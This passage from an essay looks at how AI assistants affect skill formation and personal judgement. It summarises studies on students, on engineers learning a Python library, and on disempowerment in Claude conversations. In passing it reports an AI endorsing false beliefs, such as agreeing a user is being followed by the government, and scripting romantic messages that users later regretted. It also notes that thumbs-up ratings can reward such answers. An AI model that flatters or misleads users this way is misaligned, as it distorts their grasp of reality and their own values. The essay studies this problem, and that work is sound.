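Bastani and colleagues found that students relied too heavily on GPT Base. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented the harm, but students who used it did more than twice as well in practice and no better in the exam. Their practice scores were therefore a poor measure of what they had learned. A company that judged an assistant only by the work people did with it would have rated both versions a success.

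In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin studied 52 software engineers, most of them early in their careers, who knew Python but had never used a library called Trio. The engineers all used Trio to write two features, and half had an AI assistant. Those with the assistant learned less, averaging 50% on a quiz straight afterwards while the others averaged 67%, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. They also weren't significantly faster on average.

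The gap was largest on questions about debugging. People without the assistant had run into three times as many errors during the task, and working through them probably taught them how to debug. Among people with the assistant, those who learned most asked it for explanations as well as code, according to Anthropic's account of the study. Those who had it write the code and then checked that they understood the result scored 86%, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade site. But only about 26 people had the assistant, so at most a handful worked this way. They also chose to do so, and may have been more careful programmers already.

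Both trials involved people who were still learning. The Next Web's article *Never-skilling* distinguishes experts who get worse when they stop practising from novices who never get good because they don't practise. The trials are evidence of the second problem. Copying someone requires a record of them doing the task, so useful copies will mostly be of people who can already do it. Neither trial measured whether those people would get worse, or how quickly.

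A copy of one person may keep other people from learning. If a copy of a senior engineer reviews all the code in a company, the senior engineer gets rusty and the junior engineers never get to review any. The senior engineer would then be hard to replace in ten years, because nobody would have had the practice.

The copy would also have less and less to learn from. In the ten lunches example, once the copy places all the orders, it no longer gets examples of what the person would choose. If the person gets tired of salad in the spring, the orders won't show it. The person can complain, but only if they notice that their tastes have changed.

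### Handing over judgement

People also ask AI to decide what they should think or do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often this goes wrong, using 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call someone situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

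A conversation seldom reveals someone's true values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each problem. Reality distortion potential exists when the AI could mislead someone about the facts, for example by agreeing that the government is following them. Value judgement distortion potential exists when someone lets the AI decide what is right or wrong. Action distortion potential exists when someone hands the AI decisions or actions that involve their values. A language model rated each conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard with only four levels.

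Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 severe cases a day of the most common kind.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The overall figures for severe cases are low partly because software development made up about 40% of all Claude use.

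The closest thing to substitution was a group of conversations in which the AI wrote people's romantic messages for them. It supplied the exact words and emojis and told users how many hours to wait before sending. Users sent the messages with few or no changes, then came back to ask what to say next. Some later regretted sending them and said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600. This is probably an underestimate, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

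An accurate copy would remove part of that complaint, since the message would sound like the person who sent it and might even say what they would have said. But someone who writes a difficult message to a partner often finds out what they feel by trying to put it into words. If a copy predicts those words from earlier messages, the person may send them without working out whether they are true.

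At the time, users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, so developers who train an assistant on those ratings could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues also allow that people may really want to defer to someone else, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill disempowers someone only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them, or to act on their values. For example, few people can find their way by the stars now that GPS is available, but people are no less able to get where they want to go.

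By this definition, a perfect stand-in might not disempower anyone. The definition concerns outcomes and explicitly includes actions that others take on a person's behalf, so you would remain situationally empowered if a copy always acted on your values. By the information measure of empowerment, you would be disempowered, because nothing you did would affect the result. A copy that repeats your lapses falls short even under the first definition, however well it predicts them, because lapses don't fit your values.

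I think the definition is right about navigating by the stars, but it makes losing a skill look safer than it sometimes is. Someone who relies on GPS is fine until the signal fails, much as the students with GPT Base were fine until the exam. A London taxi driver whose knowledge of the streets is no longer worth anything earns less, but can still see the world clearly and act on their values. The definition leaves out losses like the driver's because, as Sharma and colleagues say, it covers only how people act within their circumstances.

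Losing the ability to debug matters more than losing the ability to navigate by the stars, because a programmer who can't find errors has to trust the assistant that the code does what they wanted. Shen and Tamkin chose to study coding partly because people need such skills to supervise AI. Similarly, people who let a copy answer their email or vote in their place can safely forget how to do many things, but they still need to be able to recognise an answer they wouldn't have given.
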